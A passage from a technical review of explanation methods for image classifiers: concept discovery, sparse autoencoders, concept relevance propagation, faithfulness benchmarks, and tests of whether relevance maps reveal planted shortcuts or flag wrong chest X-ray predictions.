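In a user test, people studied a classifier's predictions with or without explanations and then predicted its output on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, they were right 94% of the time after seeing CRAFT explanations, 82% after Grad-CAM and 62% with no explanation. For red foxes and kit foxes, they were right 52% of the time with CRAFT and 60% with no explanation, and none of the other methods helped either. Concept discovery seems to work well when a classifier relies on one visible cue, and poorly when it confuses two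 animals that look alike.

### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT find separate components for each class. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one long list of components for all images. It is a small extra network that rebuilds each embedding $h$ from a list of features $z$, most of which are zero for any given image:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}z + b$$

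The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. In other versions, training adds a penalty for active features to the reconstruction error:

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_l |z_l|$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a component. There are usually more components than embedding dimensions, because networks appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions, with several concepts sharing each dimension.

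*BlueGlass* (2025) found an unforeseen fault this way. It trained a sparse autoencoder on Grounding DINO, an object detector, and displayed the 64 image features that activated each component most. One component responded to hands and was linked to predictions of knives and mobile phones, even when the knife or phone was missing or hard to see.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sparse autoencoder can split a single concept across several features. For example, "striped belly" might become one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Concepts that usually occur together can also merge into one feature. This makes shortcuts harder to find, since a shortcut by definition occurs together with the class.

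### A separate relevance map for each component

Concept relevance propagation draws a separate relevance map for each component, which joins *what* the network responded to with *where*. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start an ordinary backward pass of layer-wise relevance propagation, but at a chosen layer they keep only the relevance of selected feature maps, $\theta$:

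$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\,\mathbf{1}[k \in \theta]\,R_k$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[k \in \theta]$ is 1 for units in the selected feature maps and 0 for all others. Everything else works as before, so each map requires about one extra backward pass.

This separates the evidence that an ordinary map added together in the blue-tinted crow photograph.

| Relevance map for "gull" | Each sky cell | Bird's cell | Total |
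|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| "Blue" only | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| "Gull-like body" only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary map peaks on the bird, while the separate maps show that nearly all of the evidence there is the color blue. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary map showed only that the head and body mattered. Achtibat and colleagues found that the most relevant feature map responded to the dotted texture of the plumage, and another to red.

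They also chose example images by relevance, whereas most methods display the images that activate a feature map most. High activation doesn't mean that the network uses the feature for the class in question. Several feature maps responded to buttons, for instance, but maps for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop". Choosing images by relevance makes such differences easier to see.

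The method uncovered a watermark that several ImageNet classes share. In a picture of a safe, the relevance lay on a band across the centre, and the feature maps behind it responded to thin white strokes. A search for other images where one of these maps was relevant found similar watermarks, many of them hard to see, in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network still recognised the safe with the 20 most relevant feature maps in that region switched off, so the watermark helped but wasn't decisive.

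The same feature map also helped the network to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so a checker who named it "watermark" would describe its use for safes but not for pumas. Single feature maps often have several uses like this. When concept relevance propagation treats each map as a concept, that concept includes all of the map's uses.

Achtibat and colleagues then asked people whether a black border around a picture had influenced a classifier. They tested each type of explanation with 25 participants, who knew which artefact to look for.

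| Explanation | Border mattered, and people said so | Border didn't matter, and people said so |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Participants rated the concept explanations as the least clear, even though these helped them most. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence.

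### Finding a name that fits

People have to name the components found in the network. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Someone checking whether a classifier uses faces would need to work out which of these the concept represents.

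A wrong name can also lead people to choose a misleading follow-up test. If all the examples of the toy network's "blue" component show the sea, people will reasonably call it "water". Removing water from test pictures would then appear to confirm the name, but the network would still classify a crow against a blue sky as a gull.

Vision-language models can name concepts at scale. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* fits a linear map between a classifier's embedding and that of CLIP, which represents text and images in the same space. The map lets any phrase be expressed as a direction in the classifier's embedding. It could also label a discovered component with the nearest phrase on a list, but it would assign a label even when no phrase on the list fits.

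Other methods start with the names. In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), language tools propose attributes for each class, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. The method builds a concept vector from the resulting segments, then combines a map of each concept with layer-wise relevance propagation. Users don't have to collect examples, but the names come from what a language model associates with the class, not from the classifier. ConEx also filters concepts by how well they cover the object. This makes the explanations look sensible, but it would tend to discard a background such as the sky, so the filter is unsuitable for finding shortcuts.

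### Whether the components account for the class scores

Components can have clear names and still give a poor account of the classifier. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, check this by trying to recover the class scores from the explanation alone. Their measure, SURF, uses a linear stand-in for the classifier's last layer, called a surrogate:

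$$\hat{s}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,p_{c,k}(h)$$

Here $p_{c,k}(h)$ is the amount of component $k$ in the embedding and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is its stated importance for class $c$. The surrogate is simple because it represents the sum a reader would do when using the explanation. SURF compares the result with the real scores of all classes, and also compares the probabilities after the softmax on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

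Kumar and Ahuja tested the faithfulness measure before using it. The last layer's weights make a perfect explanation. Replacing the importances in that explanation with random numbers should lower its score. Replacing the components as well removes all information about the network, so a measure that still gives a high score isn't measuring faithfulness.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random components too |
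|---|---|---|---|
| SURF: error in probabilities | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure: same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's measure: same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |

ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the components and passes it to the original last layer, so the calculation does not use the importances. ConceptSHAP searches for components that preserve the classifier's accuracy. Its measure trains a small extra network on the component values, and that network can evidently learn the right answers from random components.

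Kumar and Ahuja rejected deletion tests and left them out of this comparison. They argue that nobody knows how to remove one component without disturbing the others, and that the altered values may be unlike anything the network normally produces. The objection also weakens the evidence for CRAFT's ranking, because Fel and colleagues used deletion and insertion to show that Sobol indices outperform TCAV scores.

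In the benchmark, seven discovery methods each used five components per class on a ResNet-50 network that classifies everyday objects. The bottom row repeats the fully random explanation from the check above, for the same network.

| Method | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
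| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by several directions instead of one. CDISCO uses another factorization, singular value decomposition. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. The four lowest-scoring methods reproduced the class scores no better than random numbers did, although ICE and CRAFT usually got the top class right.

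These results make ICE and CRAFT look a little worse than they are. Both fit their components to images of one class, but SURF also applies those components to images of every other class. Kumar and Ahuja name this mismatch as a main reason for the errors. Someone who reads only the "gull" components of pictures classified as gulls loses less information than the table suggests. But explaining why the classifier chose "gull" over "crow" requires the scores for both classes. The benchmark covers only the last layer and leaves out ACE. It also couldn't run ICE or CRAFT on a vision transformer, because the transformer's embedding contains negative values.

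The analyst also has to choose how many components to extract, and earlier papers used 10 or 25 with little justification. More components didn't reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests stopping there. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods barely improved or got worse.

### Sparse autoencoders against human labels

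SURF doesn't test whether people would recognise the components. Klotz and colleagues tested this for sparse autoencoders, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the embeddings of CLIP and of DINOv2, another general-purpose network. For each label, they searched for up to three features that together were active in the images with that label.

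A feature can match a label by coincidence, or because it responds to something that usually accompanies the attribute. To rule this out, they used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one, and discarded failed edits by hand. Features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

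$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average change, counting "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. A perfect autoencoder would score 2 on the birds, and features that did not respond to the edit would score 0. For the everyday scenes, the editor only removed objects, so the maximum was 1.

Autoencoders with random weights scored close to zero, as they should. Some existing measures failed this check. One gave trained and untrained autoencoders nearly the same scores, and another gave the untrained ones higher scores.

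In the common type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of active features per image, increasing the total number of features up to 2,048 kept improving the match with the bird labels, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger autoencoder has more features that happen to correlate with a label without responding to the attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, though the best size depended on the type of autoencoder and the images. On the label-matching test, all the autoencoders did much worse than linear classifiers trained on the labels, so they failed to turn much of the information in the embeddings into recognisable features.

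This is a good reason to edit an attribute before trusting a feature's name. But the test only covers attributes that somebody has labelled, and a feature for an unsuspected shortcut would match none of them. The test also does not measure whether a feature affects a class score.

### An automatic search for shortcuts

Even with good components, someone has to look through them and decide which are shortcuts. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate that decision for vision transformers. They use cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn how features in one layer contribute to the calculations of later layers. The result is a graph, or concept circuit, in which the link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

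$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

The sum over the layers between the two features measures how much the output of $s$ points in the direction that activates $t$. Some strongly linked features almost never occur together, so each weight in the circuit is multiplied by the share of cases in which both features are active.

To test the links, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly linked features of a class with their average values. Across 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered the accuracy of a supervised transformer from 70% to 44%, while replacing random features lowered it only to 66%. The links therefore capture something the network uses.

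The search for shortcuts starts from the feature that most influences a class score, then selects earlier features that are strongly linked to it but rarely active in images of the class. These images come from three collections to reduce the bias of any single one. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same two shortcuts that earlier work had found through human inspection.

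Those findings are convincing, but Chen and colleagues illustrate the search with only these two classes and don't report how often it produces false positives. A person still has to work out what each feature means, and the transcoders capture the attention steps only indirectly.

A bigger problem is the rule itself, which labels a feature the network relies on as spurious if it is rare in the class and causal if it is common. The rule works for graffiti, a shortcut that appears on some freight cars. But if nearly every gull in the collections flies over the sea, "blue" is common and strongly linked to gulls, so the search would list it as a causal feature. The basketball jerseys, present in 48 of 50 training images, would probably get the same label. A rare but legitimate feature, such as a marking visible only from one side, could be flagged as spurious. The search is most useful for shortcuts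 that appear in a minority of a class's images, and a person still needs to check strong features labelled "causal".

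## How well each method finds a fault planted on purpose

If an explanation method finds no fault in a real network, either the network is sound or the method missed the fault, and researchers can't tell which. They therefore test the method on a network with a fault they planted. They add a signal to the training images of one class, train a network on them and confirm that it relies on the signal, so they know what a good explanation should reveal. They also train a second network without the signal to measure how often the method reports a fault that isn't there.

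### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested all three kinds of explanation this way. The networks estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified ten breeds of dog. The planted signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with a single class, which for bone age was "pre-puberty".

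Adding a tag to the training images doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on it, so they measured this with a spurious score. For a signal planted in class $c$, it is

$$SC = P\big[\,\text{prediction with the signal} = c \;\big|\; \text{prediction without the signal} \neq c\,\big]$$

They took images that the network did not assign to class $c$, added the signal, and counted how many switched to $c$. They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The toy network from the crow photograph would score 1 for a blue tint, because the tint alone adds 4 to the gull score and the crow score is always 1.

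These thresholds exclude networks that rely only partly on a signal, which are probably common in practice. Hinns and Martens saw the extreme case with their zebra watermark at full strength, when the network classified every unmarked picture as a horse. A method that misses a fault that strong is unlikely to detect a weaker one.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanations in three ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
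|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty network's explanation of an image with the signal, and the ideal explanation | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal networks' explanations of an image without the signal | Low similarity |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal networks' explanations of an image with the signal | Low similarity |

The ideal relevance map puts all the relevance on the signal. This ideal slightly underrates faithful maps, because a network that switches its prediction when a tag is present may still use the hand as well. A variant of the false alarm measure compares the *normal* network's map with the same ideal. A high value means that the map highlights a signal the network doesn't use.

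### Relevance maps point at the tag either way

The measure of similarity for relevance maps was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the similarity to the ideal map for images with a tag.

| Method | Bone age: faulty | Bone age: normal | Knee: faulty | Knee: normal | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: normal |
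|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The "faulty" columns show that all four methods found the tag, but the maps of normal networks highlighted it almost as much. For dogs, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal when the network ignored the tag. Several of the other differences between faulty and normal networks are no bigger than the standard errors. Someone checking a single map of a tagged dog couldn't tell the two networks apart, which agrees with the cat-and-dog watermark study.

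Guided backpropagation scored highest in every column, including those for normal networks, so it would raise the most false alarms. But it also had the largest gap between faulty and normal networks for knees and dogs, so its maps did depend somewhat on what the network had learned.

With the blurred background, no method's maps of the faulty networks came close to the ideal. Their similarity to it ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. One likely reason is that relevance maps tend to follow edges, which blurring removes.

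### Concepts and influential images

Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV using the planted signals as concepts, along with six regions of the hand that a radiologist had marked as important for bone age. When they used the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV distinguished faulty networks from normal ones. It also didn't indicate that normal networks relied on these signals, so it produced fewer false alarms than the relevance maps. It did poorly on blur even when blur was one of the concepts.

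When they tested only the six regions, they found no statistically significant difference between the results for the faulty and normal networks. This doesn't prove that the networks treat the regions alike, but a checker would have had no obvious reason to look further for a missing concept.

Influence functions worked if the test image contained the signal. Faulty networks then had more images with the signal among their most influential training images. A user still had to choose such a test image and notice what the listed images had in common. The lists could also mislead, because faulty networks had more top images of the same class as the test image. This is expected when every training image with the signal belongs to one class, but a user could easily take it as a sign of a good classifier. The influence scores are approximate because they came from a linear stand-in for each network,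 whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original's.

The study briefly examined ACE, a discovery method. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images examined, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. ACE can therefore lose a planted signal before it uses the network. This result doesn't apply to methods that factorize feature maps, because they don't need segments.

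### Would people reject the faulty classifier?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants were in two groups, only one of which received a warning about possible spurious signals. About half of all participants had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings.

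| Explanation | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. People who saw only the predictions would have recommended it.

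Warned users of TCAV and SmoothGrad both rated the normal classifier one point higher than the faulty one, though the TCAV group rated both classifiers lower. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but these don't show that TCAV was better than SmoothGrad at separating good classifiers from bad ones. Influential images helped least, because they made people equally doubtful of both classifiers.

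*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of user studies (2024), is more favourable to relevance maps. It concludes that they are valuable for detecting bias, although in some cases people couldn't tell from the maps whether a network relied on the picture or on a caption. The studies probably disagree partly because their participants knew different things. Adebayo and colleagues note that explanations have often succeeded with signals that somebody already suspected. The black-border study of concept relevance propagation was one such case.

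### What a similarity of 0.37 shows

The claim that relevance maps fail to reveal *unknown* signals rests on the cause-for-concern measure, which is the similarity between maps from a faulty network and a normal one. Adebayo and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the method would not alert anyone. For hand X-rays without a tag, the plain gradient scored 0.37. Their rule of thumb counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps looked quite different.

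Whether that difference indicates a fault depends on how much two normal networks differ, since networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights also produce different maps. A score of 0.8 between two normal networks would mean that the fault had changed the maps a great deal, while a score of 0.37 would mean that this measure had not detected the fault. The study trained five networks of each kind, so it could easily have made this comparison, but it does not report one.

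The index can also be high or low for reasons unrelated to the network. For two maps with the same average brightness, its value in one window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C}, \qquad C = (0.03\,L)^2$$

Here $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $L$ is the software's assumed range of values. Where both maps are blank, the variances are zero and the index is 1. Two maps that are blank over the same 37% of the image and unrelated elsewhere would therefore average about 0.37.

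The setting of $L$ can matter even more. Two maps of unrelated noise, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each have a variance of 1/12, and their covariance is zero. Their index is about 0.005 with $L = 1$, but 0.997 with $L = 255$, the usual range for stored pixels. Adebayo and colleagues checked that random images scored close to zero with their settings, so this mistake doesn't affect their results. But anyone who uses their rule of thumb needs to repeat that check.

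So the 0.37 supports neither conclusion on its own. But a checker usually has one network and no normal copy to compare it with, so they would miss even a large difference between the two maps.

### A detector trained on explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the three measures are hard to interpret. Each kind of explanation needs its own measure of similarity, so a value for a relevance map can't be compared with one for a list of training images. The measures can also fail to reveal complete failure. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced the maps with pure noise, the known-signal measure fell only from a perfect 1.000 to 0.965.

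Their alternative is to train a second classifier, here called a detector, to look at an explanation and decide whether it came from a faulty or a normal network. If the explanations contain no information about the fault, the detector can only guess. With equal numbers of each, and entropy measured in bits, the detector's average loss is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}} + (\text{the detector's own shortfall})$$

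The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Detectors are rarely good enough for the last term to be zero, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, where guessing scores 50%. The noise maps scored 51%, and ideal maps scored 82%.

The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, 100 faulty and 100 normal networks learned to recognise simple shapes. The detector learned from 70 networks of each kind and was tested on explanations from the other 60. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes.

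| Explanation | Flat: square | Flat: stripe | Flat: noise | 3D: square | 3D: stripe | 3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential images (TracIn) | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concept extraction | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

All the results are better than guessing, even for the noise shortcut, which is not localized. The most surprising results come from images that had no planted signal and belonged to classes the signal never accompanied. On the 3D scenes, the detector still recognised faulty networks from the maps for these images at least 98% of the time, although a person would see nothing odd in the maps.

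This shows that explanations can contain information about a fault that people miss, but it doesn't give a checker a way to find an unknown fault. The detector had 140 labelled networks to learn from, while a checker normally has one network and no labelled examples. Each detector was also trained for a single signal, and the results don't show whether one trained on squares would notice a stripe.

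It's also unclear which differences between the maps the detector used. On those unaffected images, it scored 49% with ideal maps, which differ only where the fault affects the decision, but almost 100% with real maps. It must therefore have used some other difference in the real maps, perhaps in their overall strength or texture. The normal networks were trained on clean images, so the detector may partly have recognised networks trained on images containing the signal, whether or not they relied on it. Adding normal networks trained with the signal balanced across classes would test this.

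The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a similar approach in security research, in which classifiers use relevance maps to identify networks where someone has implanted a hidden trigger. According to the report, this may not work for object detection or segmentation, where triggers usually leave no clear trace in the maps.

### A marker that is no longer there

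A more recent experiment suggests that a relevance map can reveal a shortcut even in an image that lacks it. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, with a marker, a white square of 5 × 5 pixels, in the top left corner of every automobile image. The network's accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on clean ones. A network that had never seen the marker scored 83.5% on the marked images and 86.5% on the clean ones.

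Birchfield then counted how often the highest point of the map fell inside the marker's square.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | With marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | With marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The square covers 2.4% of the image, so chance can't explain the 92%. The top row rules out the possibility that a bright marker attracts the peak regardless of the network. If the last row is right, Grad-CAM could expose a shortcut without any images that contain it. That would differ sharply from the result for the sheep-and-cow patch, where Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the animal when the patch was missing.

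But blank maps could also explain Grad-CAM's higher figure. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the whole map is zero if the network detects no evidence for the class being explained. Common software such as NumPy and PyTorch then returns the first cell, in the top left corner, as the highest, so a blank map would count as a hit. Blank maps are plausible here because a network that relies on the marker may detect little evidence for "automobile" in a clean image. The plain gradient is less likely to be zero everywhere, which would fit its lower figure.

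Birchfield doesn't report results on clean images for the network trained without the marker. That control would be useful but might not be conclusive, since a normal network's maps may seldom be blank. A better test would be to move the marker to the bottom right corner and train again. A real effect would follow the marker, while blank maps would still "peak" at the top left. Leaving out blank maps, or reporting how many there were, would be quicker. Training another network with the marker on half the images of each class would show whether just seeing the marker in training is enough to produce the effect.

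### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of relevance maps, reference images and concepts on current networks. Later work covers parts of it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted a signal (a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted occlusion) in chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. They varied how many of these X-rays had the signal, from none to all. They then measured the share of the signal's pixels that ranked in the top 10% of the map, which avoids penalising a map for highlighting the heart too. They used only images where adding the signal changed the prediction.

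SHAP did best among the methods that can explain an existing network. It was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines, probably because its regions can cover a small tag completely but don't fit thin lines well. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the signal. Attri-Net, a classifier that builds its own maps before making a prediction, had the most balanced results, but it can't be used to check a different classifier. The measure only suits localized signals. A tint covers every pixel, and at most a tenth of them can be in the top 10%, so even a perfect map would score 0.1.

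*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) works without a normal copy of the network by comparing each prediction with the same network's usual behaviour. The study planted shortcuts in classifiers that take both an image and a text, and flagged predictions that relied unusually heavily on one of the two. The method caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, but gave false alarms on 4.4% of normal inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The test sets were small, with at most 15 inputs per group before filtering, and the method doesn't work on classifiers that take only images. It does require an input that contains the shortcut, but nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance.

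Feature synthesis generates new images that strongly activate the network, in the hope that a planted trigger will appear in them. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduced a benchmark for this with triggers that people can see. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), people picked the correct trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and a competition entry later set a new record. Choosing from a list is easier than finding an unknown fault, because the right answer is always on the list. The competition therefore also included four secret triggers that entrants could find by any method.

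*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) still describes complex shortcuts as difficult to find with standard explanation software alone. A new test of all three methods could start from the images made by Dembinsky and colleagues, who planted a patch, a background and a colour cast at several strengths and trained both a convolutional network and a vision transformer on them. The test would then include the partly faulty networks that the 2022 study left out, as well as a shortcut, the colour cast, that has no edges for a relevance map to highlight.

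## Telling whether a single prediction is wrong

Many users see one image, one label and one explanation, and have to accept or reject the label. Planted faults instead test whether an explanation can reveal a problem with a whole network, and people in the 200-person dog-breed study also judged whole classifiers.

Knowing that a network has a fault isn't enough to tell whether a particular prediction is wrong. The toy network relies on blue, but it still labels a gull over the sea correctly.

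| Photograph | Gull score | Part from "blue" | Crow score | Probability of gull | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 95% | Right |
| Crow against the sky | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1 | 90% | Wrong |

In both photographs, most of the relevance falls on the background. A user who rejected every prediction with a map like this would also reject the correct one. The user could also accept a wrong prediction, because a network can confuse two similar species even when all its evidence comes from the bird.

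A classifier's confidence can warn that a prediction is wrong without an explanation method. Confidence can be measured as the probability of the predicted class or the margin by which a score passes a threshold. It is far from perfect, since the toy network has 90% confidence in its wrong prediction. But it takes no extra computation, so an explanation is only worth adding to detect wrong predictions if it catches errors that confidence misses.

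### Chest X-rays from three hospital datasets

Chapagai and colleagues ran this comparison on a large scale. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on other X-rays from the same hospital and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings in each of 25,554 X-rays.

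A network flags a finding when its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which the researchers set using NIH images. The measure of confidence was the margin

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The flags needed checking, because between 47% and 66% of them were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

To turn each relevance map into a number, Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly the relevance is concentrated on the chest:

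$$E = \frac{\sum_{u\in R} L(u)\,\big/\sum_{u\in\Omega} L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

$L(u)$ is the positive relevance at pixel $u$, $R$ is the chest region and $\Omega$ is the whole image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the relevance, the enrichment is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Relevance spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

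If sensible maps accompanied correct decisions, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for using enrichment to distinguish the convolutional network's correct flags from its wrong ones.

| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence (margin) | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change from adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

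The detector in the bottom row combined the margin with a second sign of confidence, how little the probability changed when the X-ray was mirrored. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then tested it on all the other patients. For the transformer, enrichment raised the AUC by at most 0.005. For both networks and all three datasets, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

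### Why a false alarm can have a sensible map

A network raises a confident false alarm because it detects strong evidence for a finding. The class-activation-map identity shows that the map only spreads that evidence over the image. The evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding. For example, a nipple shadow can resemble a lung nodule, and a map that highlights the shadow looks much like a map of a real nodule.

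The measurements fit this account. At every site, the convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1. Enrichment depends on where the evidence is, while the margin depends on how much there is, and the two were almost uncorrelated for flagged findings. Enrichment therefore added information beyond the margin, but it did little to distinguish correct flags from wrong ones.

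A map that points to the wrong place is also weak evidence of an error. Radiologists at Stanford outlined 520 findings. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

### A relationship that reversed between hospitals

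For the convolutional network, the link between enrichment and correctness changed direction. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often *wrong*. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were more often right. The detector fitted at NIH gave enrichment a negative weight, which is why it did worse in Hanoi than the detector without enrichment. The enrichment of LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so the reversal wasn't a quirk of Grad-CAM.

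Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings. As a toy example, suppose maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.8, maps for a thickened lung lining always have 1.4, and each hospital has 100 flags of each kind.

| Hospital | Heart flags that are right | Lining flags that are right | AUC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

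At hospital A, a random correct flag has a higher enrichment than a random wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They tie with probability 0.48, and counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. Within either finding, every flag has the same enrichment, so enrichment cannot separate correct flags from wrong ones. The real data look similar, with a median AUC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi when the researchers analysed each finding separately.

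Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the sign but gave no clear improvement for wrong flags. Local refitting did, however, help detect *missed* findings at the outside hospitals, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and hospital. Missed findings had more concentrated evidence than correct negatives, as expected if the network responded to something but too weakly to pass the threshold.

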